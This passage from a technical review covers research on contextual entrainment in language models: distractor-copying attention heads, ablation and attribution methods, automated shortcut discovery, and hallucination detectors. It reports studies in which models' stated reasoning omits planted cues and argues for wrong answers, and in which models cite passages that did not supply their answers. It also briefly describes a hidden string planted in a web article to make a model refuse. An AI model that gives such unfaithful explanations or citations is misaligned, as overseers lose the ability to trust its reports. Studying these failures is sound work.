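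Δ_t = logit(t | context and question) − logit(t | question alone)

The next table applies it to the Tokyo prompt with invented numbers.

| | Question alone | With the sentence about Japan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Beijing" | 17 | 18 | +1 |
| Logit of "Tokyo" | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Lead of "Beijing" | 9 | 6 | −3 |

Both cities' scores rise, but the score for "Tokyo" rises more. The odds of "Beijing" against "Tokyo" fall from e⁹, or about 8,100 to 1, to e⁶, or about 400 to 1, so the model still answers correctly. If the model had learned the fact less well, so that "Beijing" started at 10, the same changes would have left "Beijing" at 11 and "Tokyo" at 12, and the model would have answered incorrectly.

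### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues measured these changes in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, using 15 kinds of fact. They used related, irrelevant, random and *counterfactual* (false) contexts. The table gives the average results for the related, irrelevant and random contexts in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Context | Example before the question about mangoes | Change in distracting word's logit | Distracting word's probability | Change in right answer's logit |
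|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | +4.08 | 0.48% to 3% | +0.75 |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | +4.92 | 0.008% to 0.25% | −1.23 |
| Random | Promotion | +4.01 | 0.03% to 0.35% | −1.17 |

Niu and colleagues report that a distracting word's probability can rise by a factor of 10 to 100. In these averages, the factor is about 30 for irrelevant sentences, 10 for random words, and six for related sentences, whose distracting words were already more plausible answers. Even after these increases, an irrelevant or random word has a probability of well under 1%, so this kind of entrainment will seldom make it the answer.

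Related sentences also tended to help, raising the right answer's average probability from 39% to 47%. For questions about a country's language, the probability rose from 23% to 56%, but for questions about a landmark's continent, it fell from 36% to 28%.

False statements had a larger effect than true ones. After "Japan is in Africa", a question about Greece raised the logit of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". "Africa" also ended with the higher logit, so its larger rise wasn't just due to a lower starting point. The false statement doesn't create a knowledge conflict over the answer, because a claim about Japan doesn't determine where Greece is.

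In one example, the context was "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", and the question was about the capital of Nigeria. "Moscow" became the fourth most probable next token, and "Berlin" became the second. Literal copying cannot explain "Berlin", which was not in the prompt. The model had probably combined "Germany" with the idea of a capital.

### Searching for the heads responsible

With 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible combinations to switch off, far too many to test. Testing heads one at a time would miss those that act together. Niu and colleagues instead had an optimisation procedure learn a *mask*, a list of the heads to switch off. The procedure repeats four steps:

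1. It uses an adjustable number for each head to decide whether to switch that head off.
2. It runs the model on prompts that contain a distractor.
3. It measures the right answer's lead over the distracting word.
4. It adjusts the numbers to increase that lead while switching off as few heads as possible.

If M is the lead with the mask applied, H the number of heads, and p_h the learned probability of switching off head h, the procedure minimises

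L = −M + (λ / H) Σ_h p_h

where λ sets the penalty for switching off more heads. A head is either on or off, which gives the optimiser no gradual change to follow, so it uses a smooth approximation when it calculates the adjustments. The model's own weights never change.

For questions about capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table gives the average logits on the test prompts.

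| | All heads on, question alone | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, question alone | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distracting capital | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Lead | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |

With all heads on, the context raised the distracting capital's score by 4.24. With the 36 heads off, the increase was only 0.14, while the right capital's score still rose by 1.72. The ablation therefore removed most of the harm from the related sentence and kept the benefit. However, the right capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so the model made no errors for the ablation to correct.

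Searches on the other 14 kinds of fact selected between 30 and 110 heads each. For all 15 kinds, the selected heads made up roughly 3 to 10% of the total, and the right answer's lead increased.

#### Side effects

Niu and colleagues conclude that removing the capital heads did little damage to other abilities. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's three most probable tokens. By that measure, addition stayed at 100%, and spelling correction and translation lost at most three percentage points.

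Niu and colleagues' results on other facts are harder to trust. After the ablation, the top-3 and top-10 scores are identical for all 15 kinds of fact, which suggests a mistake in the table. The top-10 score for landmarks' continents fell from 97% to 83%, and top-1 accuracy for landmarks' countries fell from 72% to 54.5%. They set aside the top-1 scores because some questions have several good answers (an apple can be red or green), but that reason doesn't apply to the country of most landmarks, which has only one right answer.

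### Are the heads specific to one kind of fact?

Each search selected different heads, so Niu and colleagues argue that entrainment heads are specific to a task or relation. They also tested the 36 capital heads on other relations. The table shows the right answer's lead for some of the results.

| Relation | Heads selected for it | All heads on | Its own heads off | Capital heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
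| Country's largest city | 33 | 8.68 | 13.35 | 13.27 |
| Country's language | 30 | 6.20 | 8.95 | 8.28 |
| Landmark's continent | 52 | 2.51 | 9.14 | 8.14 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 56 | 0.97 | 11.16 | 4.59 |
| Company's headquarters | 90 | 3.94 | 14.68 | 6.81 |
| Product's maker | 110 | 3.62 | 16.47 | 7.42 |

The capital heads helped in every case, and for a country's largest city they worked almost as well as the heads selected for that relation. They did much worse on companies and products, but the searches for those relations had selected two to three times as many heads. Some of the apparent specificity may therefore be due to the difference in the number of heads.

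The search is also somewhat unstable. Five further runs on capitals selected 60 to 96 heads, compared with 36 in the main result. Any two runs shared 32 to 55% of the heads that either selected. That is far more than the 3 to 5% expected by chance, but two searches can still differ a lot for the same relation. Different lists for different relations are therefore weak evidence that the relations use different heads.

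#### A shared set of heads

Zheng and Shi tested specificity more directly. They used 19 relations in four families: associations (France and Paris), attributes (banana and yellow), parts and wholes (wheel and car), and taxonomy (sparrow and bird). Every distractor was a true statement about another subject in the same relation. They searched for heads using single relations, families, and a mixture of all the relations, then switched off the 80 highest-ranked heads from each search.

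Their score, called recovery, is the share of the lost lead that an ablation restores:

R = (M_ablated − M_distracted) / (M_clean − M_distracted)

In the invented Tokyo example, the distractor reduced the lead from 9 to 6. If the ablation brings the lead back to 9, R is 1, which means full recovery. If the ablation raises the lead to 10.5, R is 4.5/3, or 1.5.

A score above 1 means that the model prefers the right answer to the distracting one more strongly than it did on the bare question, so a higher score is not always a better repair. In the earlier results on capitals, ablating the 36 heads would score about 1.8 by this formula, because it increased the lead to 13.20, 2.44 more than on the bare question. Of that excess, 0.86 also appeared when the model had no context, so it had nothing to do with undoing a distraction. The other 1.58 came from the context, which still raised the right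 answer after the ablation.

Zheng and Shi's main comparison gives these average recoveries:

| Heads switched off | Associations | Attributes | Parts and wholes | Taxonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all relations | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| Specific to the relation | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| Shared within the family | 1.49 | 1.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.31 |

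The shared set did slightly better on average, but the difference between 1.46 and 1.40 is too small to settle the dispute. The relation-specific sets did better in two of the four families. They also did better when the researchers switched off only 20 heads, with a recovery of 0.30 compared with 0.21.

Other results are stronger evidence for shared heads. On average, the shared set had 33 heads in common with each relation-specific set, while random sets of that size would have about six. Heads selected for a relation in one family also increased the lead on relations in other families by an average of 2.80, about 60% of the 4.72 increase from a relation's own heads.

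Zheng and Shi also emphasise that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one relation-specific set. This overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of those 80.

The evidence fits a mixture of shared and specialised heads. Of the 80-head sets tested, the one with the highest recovery (1.55) combined 40 shared heads, 20 for the family and 20 for the relation. But turning off the shared set did less damage to other recall than turning off the heads selected for capitals. On questions from other relations with no distractor, top-3 accuracy was 82.9% with all heads on, 84.1% without the shared heads and 72.3% without the capital heads. Without the capital heads, accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to fell from 85.6% to 41.7%. This side effect is much larger than the one Niu and colleagues reported, though they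 turned off 36 heads rather than 80.

The main experiments used only Llama-3.1-8B. Replications on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed similar overlap between sets and the same gradual decline from related to unrelated relations. This strengthens the case for a shared component, but the comparison of 1.46 with 1.40 comes only from Llama-3.1-8B.

#### A study that ranks the sets the other way

A June 2026 study reached the opposite ranking. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more probable a whole sentence becomes as a reply after it has appeared in the prompt. If the sentence c has n tokens, their measure is

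E = (1/n) Σ_i [log P(c_i | context, question, earlier tokens of c) − log P(c_i | question, earlier tokens of c)]

The average across six models was 2.02, so the tokens became about 7.5 times (e^2.02) as probable, as a geometric mean. Switching off heads selected for each relation cut the average to 0.05, while switching off a shared set cut it only to 1.11.

The number of heads may explain most of the disagreement. Liu and Chu's shared set contained the heads that at least half of the relation-specific searches had selected, only 2 to 4% of all heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be about 20 to 40. When Zheng and Shi switched off the heads that their own searches had selected most often, recovery was 0.36 with 20 heads and 0.64 with 40. A reduction from 2.02 to 1.11 is 45%, which is between those two values.

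The two studies also measured different things. Once a model has repeated "Paris is part of", an induction head can match that exact prefix and copy "France". The sentence-level score therefore includes both this copying and the rise that does not require a matching prefix.

Reducing entrainment did not restore much accuracy. In Liu and Chu's tests, a true but irrelevant sentence before the question reduced average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Ablating the relation-specific sets removed nearly all the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1%, and ablating the shared set raised it to 64.5%. Either most of these errors had another cause, or the ablation did damage that offset the benefit.

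A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction training also suggests that entrainment alone is a poor predictor of errors. The model's entrainment score was almost the same before the training (2.11) and after it (2.14). But contexts reduced its accuracy by an average of 31.9 percentage points before the training and only 9.5 after it.

### Memory heads and context heads

A similar dispute concerns attention heads in knowledge conflicts. According to Niu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues (2024) divided heads into *memory heads*, which favour what the model learned in training, and *context heads*, which favour the prompt. If those roles were fixed, switching off context heads would make a model rely more on what it learned in training, and switching off memory heads would make it follow the prompt.

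Niu and colleagues object that this classification assigns each head one role throughout the model, whereas their searches selected different heads for different relations. They also object that Jin and colleagues examined each head in isolation. Zheng and Shi view Jin and colleagues' work more favourably because its interventions sometimes also worked on new relations and prompt formats, which fits Zheng and Shi's account of shared heads.

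The two lines of research also use different prompts. "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" creates a knowledge conflict if the question is about Germany, but not if it is about Nigeria. The heads that help a model choose between two sources for one fact may not be the ones that raise an irrelevant word's score. The labels also should not be treated as fixed, because there is evidence that memory and context heads can switch roles when a conflict changes slightly.

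### What switching off a head can prove

If switching off a set of heads reduces a distracting word's score, those heads affect that score in that model and on those prompts. Controls can rule out the possibility that any damage to the model would reduce the score too. When Zheng and Shi switched off 80 random heads, recovery was slightly negative (−0.09), and with random heads from the same layers it was −0.32.

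This doesn't show what the heads do. A head might copy the distracting word, pass on a signal that another component needs, or help the model recognise that the answer should be a city. The search uses the known right answer and favours any change that increases that answer's lead, whether or not the change involves copying.

Setting a head's output to zero can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Zheng and Shi therefore tested replacement outputs on 100 cases. They ran each question without the distractor, saved the shared heads' outputs at the answer position, and swapped them in when they ran the question with the distractor. This restored 60.4% of the lost lead, compared with 6.5% for heads that their searches had rarely selected.

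The result is good evidence that the shared heads carry information from the distractor. It also suggests that some of the effect of zeroing comes from something other than that information, although zeroing also changed the heads at every position, while the swap changed them only at the last position.

A successful ablation also does not prove that these are the only heads involved. Networks often contain backup components that take over when others stop working, which may be why repeated searches select different sets of heads. All of these experiments used short questions, most with single-word distractors or one-sentence contexts, so it is uncertain whether the same heads matter when a model reads several retrieved pages.

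### Effects of model size

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that whether larger models ignore distractors better depends on the context. They measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, an openly released family from 2023 with 111 million to 13 billion parameters.

| Context | Rise in distracting word's logit, 111M | Rise, 13B | Right answer's lead with context, 111M | Lead, 13B |
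|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 9.69 | 2.30 | −5.53 | 1.03 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | 5.54 | 8.24 |

They summarise each trend as a power law, E(N) = aN^b, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b is −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words, so with each tenfold increase in size, the effect of a false statement falls by about half and that of a random word rises by about two-thirds. In Pythia, another older model family, the trends had the same directions but were smaller. Between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, the rise after false statements shrank from 4.85 to 2.06, and the rise after random words grew from 1.68 to 2.78.

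Niu and colleagues say that their findings did not differ between larger and smaller models, but their averages for Llama-2 show the same pattern. The rise for random words was larger in the 13-billion-parameter version than in the 7-billion-parameter version (3.91 versus 1.89), while the rise for related sentences was smaller (3.63 versus 4.10).

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. That is true of the change in logit, but the right answer's final lead grew with model size in all four contexts, as the last two columns of the table show. With a random word in the prompt, the odds of the right answer against that word were about 15 times higher in the largest Cerebras-GPT model than in the smallest, because the larger model's knowledge of the answer improved by more than its copying increased.

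The fall from 9.69 to 2.30 also overstates the growth in resistance to false statements. About a third of the fall occurs because the larger model already gave the false answer a higher logit on the bare question. This makes sense if Munich becomes a more plausible answer to a model as it learns more about Germany.

To explain the opposite trends, Kukreja and colleagues propose that larger models are better at both copying and filtering out inappropriate content, but that the filtering works only on meaningful contexts. They did not look inside the models to test this. The explanation also does not easily account for their irrelevant contexts, such as "Dolphins are mammals", which are meaningful and true but follow the same trend as random words. Perhaps the trend depends on whether the distracting word could plausibly answer the question. A model needs geographical knowledge to reject "Munich"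 as a capital, but not to reject "mammals".

#### Different meanings of "counterfactual"

Liu and Chu compared 20 newer models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sentence-level entrainment generally fell as models got larger. For opinion statements, it fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter version. It also fell for true factual statements, but rose slightly for counterfactual ones, the reverse of the trend in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia.

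The papers use "counterfactual" for different kinds of prompt:

| Study | Counterfactual context | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | The capital city of Germany is Moscow. | What is the capital of Nigeria? |
| Kukreja and colleagues | The capital of Germany is Munich. | What is the capital of Germany? |
| Liu and Chu | Tokyo is part of France. | Which country is Tokyo in? |

The false statement is about a different subject in the first case and contradicts the right answer in the other two. The strong influence of false statements in Niu and colleagues' experiments therefore can't confirm or refute either trend with size.

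The other two studies may disagree because they used different measures. Kukreja and colleagues scored only the false answer, "Munich", whereas Liu and Chu averaged over every token in the sentence, including words such as "is part of". A larger model could be less likely to produce the false answer and still be more likely to repeat the rest of the sentence. The definitions don't explain the disagreement, since both studies used false statements about the subject of the question. But the models also came from different families and periods, and these results alone don't show which difference matters.

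### Errors that combine a class with a cue

Liu and Chu also found that an opinion statement in the prompt made other opinion statements more probable, even ones that were not in the prompt and did not address the question. This trend has more to do with meaning than with copying. Log-probability per token increased by about 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest model of each family and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models extract more of the context's topic and style and apply them to the reply.

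Cheng and colleagues describe a more specific case, which they call class-based errors. In their example of the film and the Honda, the model took the abstract class (languages) from the question and chose "Japanese" because of a cue in the unrelated sentence. A method that measures only the words in the context would miss this error.

The rise of "Berlin" after the false statement about Moscow looks like the same kind of combination, with capitals as the class and Germany as the cue. When Niu and colleagues switched off the 36 heads, "Moscow" dropped from 4th place to 68th and "Berlin" from 2nd to 53rd. At least in this example, the heads that raised a copied word also helped raise a word the model had inferred.

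The distracting answer always appears in the prompt in Zheng and Shi's benchmark, so the benchmark can't show how general this is. A direct test would be to switch off their shared heads on prompts such as the one about Honda and measure whether "Japanese" is still the most likely answer.

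## Tracing an answer to the cue that caused it

Most developers cannot switch off attention heads in the model they use, but they can often find which part of a prompt caused a wrong answer by changing the prompt and rerunning it several times.

### One wrong answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks who founded the Canadian branch of a company called Norvale. A search returns three documents. A history of the company names its founder, Erik Lund, five times. A page about the branch correctly names Mary Osei as its founder. A report on the Canadian market mentions neither. The model answers "Erik Lund".

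A developer could investigate in four steps:

1. Ask the question without any documents, to see what the model answers from parametric knowledge.
2. Remove each document in turn.
3. Put the suspected document back and edit only the suspected cue.
4. Run every version many times, including the original, to see how much the answers vary by chance.

The table gives invented results for 100 runs of each version.

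| Prompt | Osei (right) | Lund | Berg | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three documents | 31 | 64 | 0 | 5 |
| No documents | 3 | 12 | 0 | 85 |
| Without the company history | 88 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Without the branch page | 2 | 90 | 0 | 8 |
| Without the market report | 33 | 61 | 0 | 6 |
| History with "Lund" changed to "Berg" | 32 | 3 | 60 | 5 |
| History that names Lund once, then says "he" | 58 | 36 | 0 | 6 |

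Without documents, the model rarely outputs "Lund", so the error doesn't come mainly from its memory. Without the history, it is right 88 times, so it can get the right answer from the branch page. The history is therefore the cause, and the "Berg" edit shows that the model takes the name from it. In the last row, the history contains the same claim about who founded the company but repeats the name less often. The error rate falls from 64% to 36%, so about half of the history's effect comes from the repetition.

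A single run of each version could have been misleading. The original prompt already produces the right answer 31% of the time. If the developer removed the harmless market report and asked once, there would be about a one-in-three chance of getting "Osei" and blaming the wrong document. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, each measured over n runs, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

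With 100 runs for each prompt, the standard error of the difference between 64% and 61% is about 7 percentage points, so this 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The drop from 64% to 6% is more than ten times its standard error. If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the developer can instead compare the probabilities it assigns to the two names.

Removing the history also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining documents, and some answers are unstable enough to change for that reason alone. Replacing the history with an unrelated document of the same length would check for this.

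An edit can give a misleading result if it leaves a copy of the original fact in the context. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in retrieved passages with a false one to see whether the model's answer would follow. At first, their program changed the passages but not their titles, so a model that read the original date in a title seemed to be answering from memory. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from memory.

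### Removing many sentences at random

Removing documents one at a time fails to identify the cause of an error when two of them contain the same cue. Suppose two pages both name Lund, and either is enough to produce the wrong answer. Removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither page appears to matter. But if a program keeps or drops each page at random, the wrong answer appears in every trial that includes the first page and in only half of the trials without it. The same comparison reveals the second page's effect.

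Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a general method of *context attribution*, which means finding the parts of a prompt that led a model to write a given statement. The method splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and removes a random selection of them, about half on average. It then measures how probable the model's original response is with what remains, and repeats this for other random selections. Finally, it fits a linear model to the results:

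log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

Here v_i is 1 if sentence i stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and f(v) is the probability of the original response. The weight w_i is the sentence's attribution score. A weight of 2 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by e², or about 7.4. To attribute one statement within a long response, the method uses the probability of that statement given the text before it.

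The method assumes that only a few sentences matter. Its fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero, so the method can work with fewer trials than there are sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response.

It also assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale. The two pages about Lund violate this assumption, because the second adds nothing once the first is there. The fit would still give both pages positive weights, but it would predict the wrong effect for removing both. A text with half its sentences missing also may not make sense, for instance if "he" remains but the sentence with the name is gone.

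The method needs one pass through the model for each trial, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 trials. Scoring an existing response takes less computation than writing a new one, but it requires token probabilities that some commercial services don't provide. Testing sentences one at a time would take one pass per sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one of their datasets averaged 166 sentences. *ContextCite* with 32 trials matched or beat that approach on two small models, and did at least as well as scores based on attention weights. The attention scores were nearly as good on Llama-3-8B but poor on Phi-3-mini, so high attention to a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence caused the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) starts from the same linear model and learns how to estimate its weights from attention.

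Attribution can correct a mistaken diagnosis. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a string of characters in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but the attribution method traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the hidden string.

#### When the model already knew the answer

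Removal works less well for telling whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's parametric knowledge. If a passage states a fact that the model also knows, the model may give the same answer with or without the passage, even if it took the answer from the passage the first time.

Abbas and colleagues therefore labelled each answer as coming from the passages or from memory, depending on whether it changed with their edit, and compared these labels with the scores of ten attribution methods. They measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing passages one at a time had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the context averaged 0.79, which is still too low to flag individual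 answers reliably.

The labels are also a problem. Most of the edited facts were dates, and the share of answers that Abbas and colleagues labeled as coming from memory depended on how far they had moved the date.

| Change in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A later edit can't change where the original answer came from. Some of these models probably did read the original date in the passage, then answered from memory when the new date looked absurd. That would fit *ClashEval*'s finding that models are more likely to reject a document when its answer is far from their own. An edit shows what a model does when the passage conflicts with its memory, which isn't always what it did when the two agreed, so small, plausible edits are better for tracing an error.

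### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspects

All of these tests start from one answer and a prompt whose parts can be removed. But a spurious feature learned in training may affect thousands of answers without anyone having thought of it. The usual way to look for such features is to count which words appear with which label. This shows only that a correlation exists in the data, not whether the model uses it.

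Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search and the check. They mainly studied BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, trained as classifiers on MNLI. In this dataset, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a line of Python code that is true or false for any example. Another model checks the code.
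2. A program runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those that go with one label more often than chance would explain. The association must appear again in examples set aside for the purpose.
3. The program looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier gives that label unusually often there, the pattern goes on to the last stage.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The pattern counts as a shortcut if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

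The first stage produced 625 candidate patterns for MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, applied the statistical tests, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. The last stage confirmed nine of them in BERT and six in RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | Confirmed in |
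|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share over half their words | Follows | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

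Researchers already knew about the word overlap and negation cues, so finding them again is a good sign that the search works. The difference between the two models is more useful because counts from the dataset could not have revealed it.

The last row is weak evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model, though Ravuru and Srivastava also cite it as proof. Removing the pattern had about as large an effect as removing some of the confirmed ones, but the test had only 27 pairs of examples, compared with 78 for the row above. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test this small would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

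On film reviews, the procedure found words such as "terrible" and "superb" that correlated strongly with the verdict, but the last stage confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this a success because these words express the opinion the model is supposed to detect. I would consider the result weaker evidence if the replacement words were just as negative.

The edits had to preserve the verdict, so edits that remove "terrible" will usually replace it with another unfavourable phrase. The test therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on one short list of words, which is much weaker than showing that it doesn't use them.

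The third dataset consisted of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, and they covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked. A search based on single-word counts returned only insults. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 43 points, but this overstates their effect because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment together and may have removed an insult too. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT.

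A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the right label. A full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees. The method's main limit is that every pattern must fit into a line of code, which rules out most shortcuts based on topic, tone or meaning. The link from yellow to school buses, for example, would be hard to find this way. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed shortcuts only in classifiers. They ran the first two stages on data about which chatbot replies people prefer and found, for example, that apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one side of the safety comparisons, but they didn't test whether any model relies on such patterns.

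### Asking the model

Reading the model's own explanation of how it reached an answer would take far less work. Researchers test such explanations by planting a cue, selecting the answers that the cue changed, and counting how many of the explanations for those answers mention it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) traced answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to cues they had added to the prompts. In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions. In another test, suggesting a wrong answer lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy on 13 tasks by about 36 percentage points when the prompt had no worked examples. The models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned either cue and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong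 option.

Reasoning models do somewhat better. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

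Citations also indicate where an answer came from, and Abbas and colleagues found that they can be just as unreliable. In the four larger models they tested, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as answers from the passages. The cited passages couldn't have supplied the answers from memory, because the edit had removed the original value from every passage.

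Automatic programs that judge whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That may be true of ordinary citations, but here no passage agreed with the answer on the disputed value, and a careful comparison of the dates would have exposed the mismatch, so at least part of the failure must come from the checking programs.

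Larger models may be more likely to mention conflicts between a source and what they remember. In 26% of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave both the edited value and the remembered one and objected to the source. The smaller Qwen models almost never gave such answers. Luo and colleagues found that some recent models mention these conflicts more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so a developer should read both.

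A model's admission that it relied on a cue is still useful because it gives the investigator something specific to remove. GPT-4o, for example, called a remark about a mystery novel a direct clue to a patient's virus. But an explanation that doesn't mention a cue is only weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Programs that try to detect false answers often rely on signs of uncertainty. They may measure the probability the model assigned to its own words, ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these signs appear when a spurious correlation causes the error.

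The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and an employer's city. They controlled the correlation between surnames and a linked attribute with a number, ρ. A person's surname determined that attribute with probability ρ, as a surname ending in "-kov" might suggest a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the program picked the attribute at random. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on texts about 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded descriptions of each.

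To test the detectors, the researchers asked where 2,000 people from the training data were born, then asked the same about invented people, created by changing middle names. A good detector should recognise the answers about the invented people as unfounded. Some detectors did this well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9, including the classifier trained on internal states. The same thing happened when the researchers added the biographies to the training of SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model.

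Confidence is no help here, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there are 100 possible cities. With ρ at 0, the best guess about a stranger has a 1% chance of being right, and a model that has learned the data well will show low confidence. With ρ at 0.9, the city associated with the surname has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/100, or about 90%. The model should then be confident, because its answer would be right for most people with that surname.

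The test is slightly unfair for the same reason. No answer about a person who doesn't exist can be right, so the test counts a well-founded guess as a failure. But the problem remains for real people the model has never read about. The model would be right about roughly nine in ten of them and wrong about the rest, with the same confidence each time. If it has only the surname to go on, nothing would make its internal state differ between right and wrong guesses, so a detector that reads only that state couldn't tell them apart.

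Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel regression, a simpler kind of learning. In one region of their artificial data, 99% of the labels are +1 and the rest are −1, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. As the training set grows, the model's output for new points in that region approaches 0.98, so any confidence threshold below that accepts them. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but would not generalise. The proof extends to neural networks only when they are wide enough to behave like kernel regression, and real language models may not behave that way.

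Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose. The models refused less often, and they answered fewer questions correctly about people they had been trained on. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

#### Tests on existing models

Nobody can set ρ for a model that is already trained, so Wang and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. They took factual questions from SimpleQA and measured how often the things named in the question appear in the same articles as those in the model's answer:

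J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

They sorted the answers into five groups by this score. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models gave more confident and more consistent answers when the score was higher. That result is hard to interpret because right answers also tend to share articles with the question, and a model has good reason to be confident in right answers.

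The detector results are more informative because they measure how well a detector separates right answers from wrong ones within each group. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector did worse as the score rose, and in the top group most were barely better than chance. The researchers couldn't run these tests on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3 because the companies' interfaces don't provide the necessary numbers.

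In one example, the question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The score for "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, about eight times the score for "computer scientist" and the right society. This fits the idea that her profession determined the answer, but it is only a correlation, like the document counts for GPT-J.

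Editing the question would test this directly. If the model gives the same society for other computer scientists but changes its answer when the question calls her a historian, then the profession is the cue. The test is even cleaner with the invented people, because a researcher can change only the surname. Wang and colleagues found that answers about strangers matched the surname's usual city more often as ρ rose. Such a test can expose a confident error that the detectors miss, but someone must first suspect that the surname is the cue.

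## Remedies applied when the model answers

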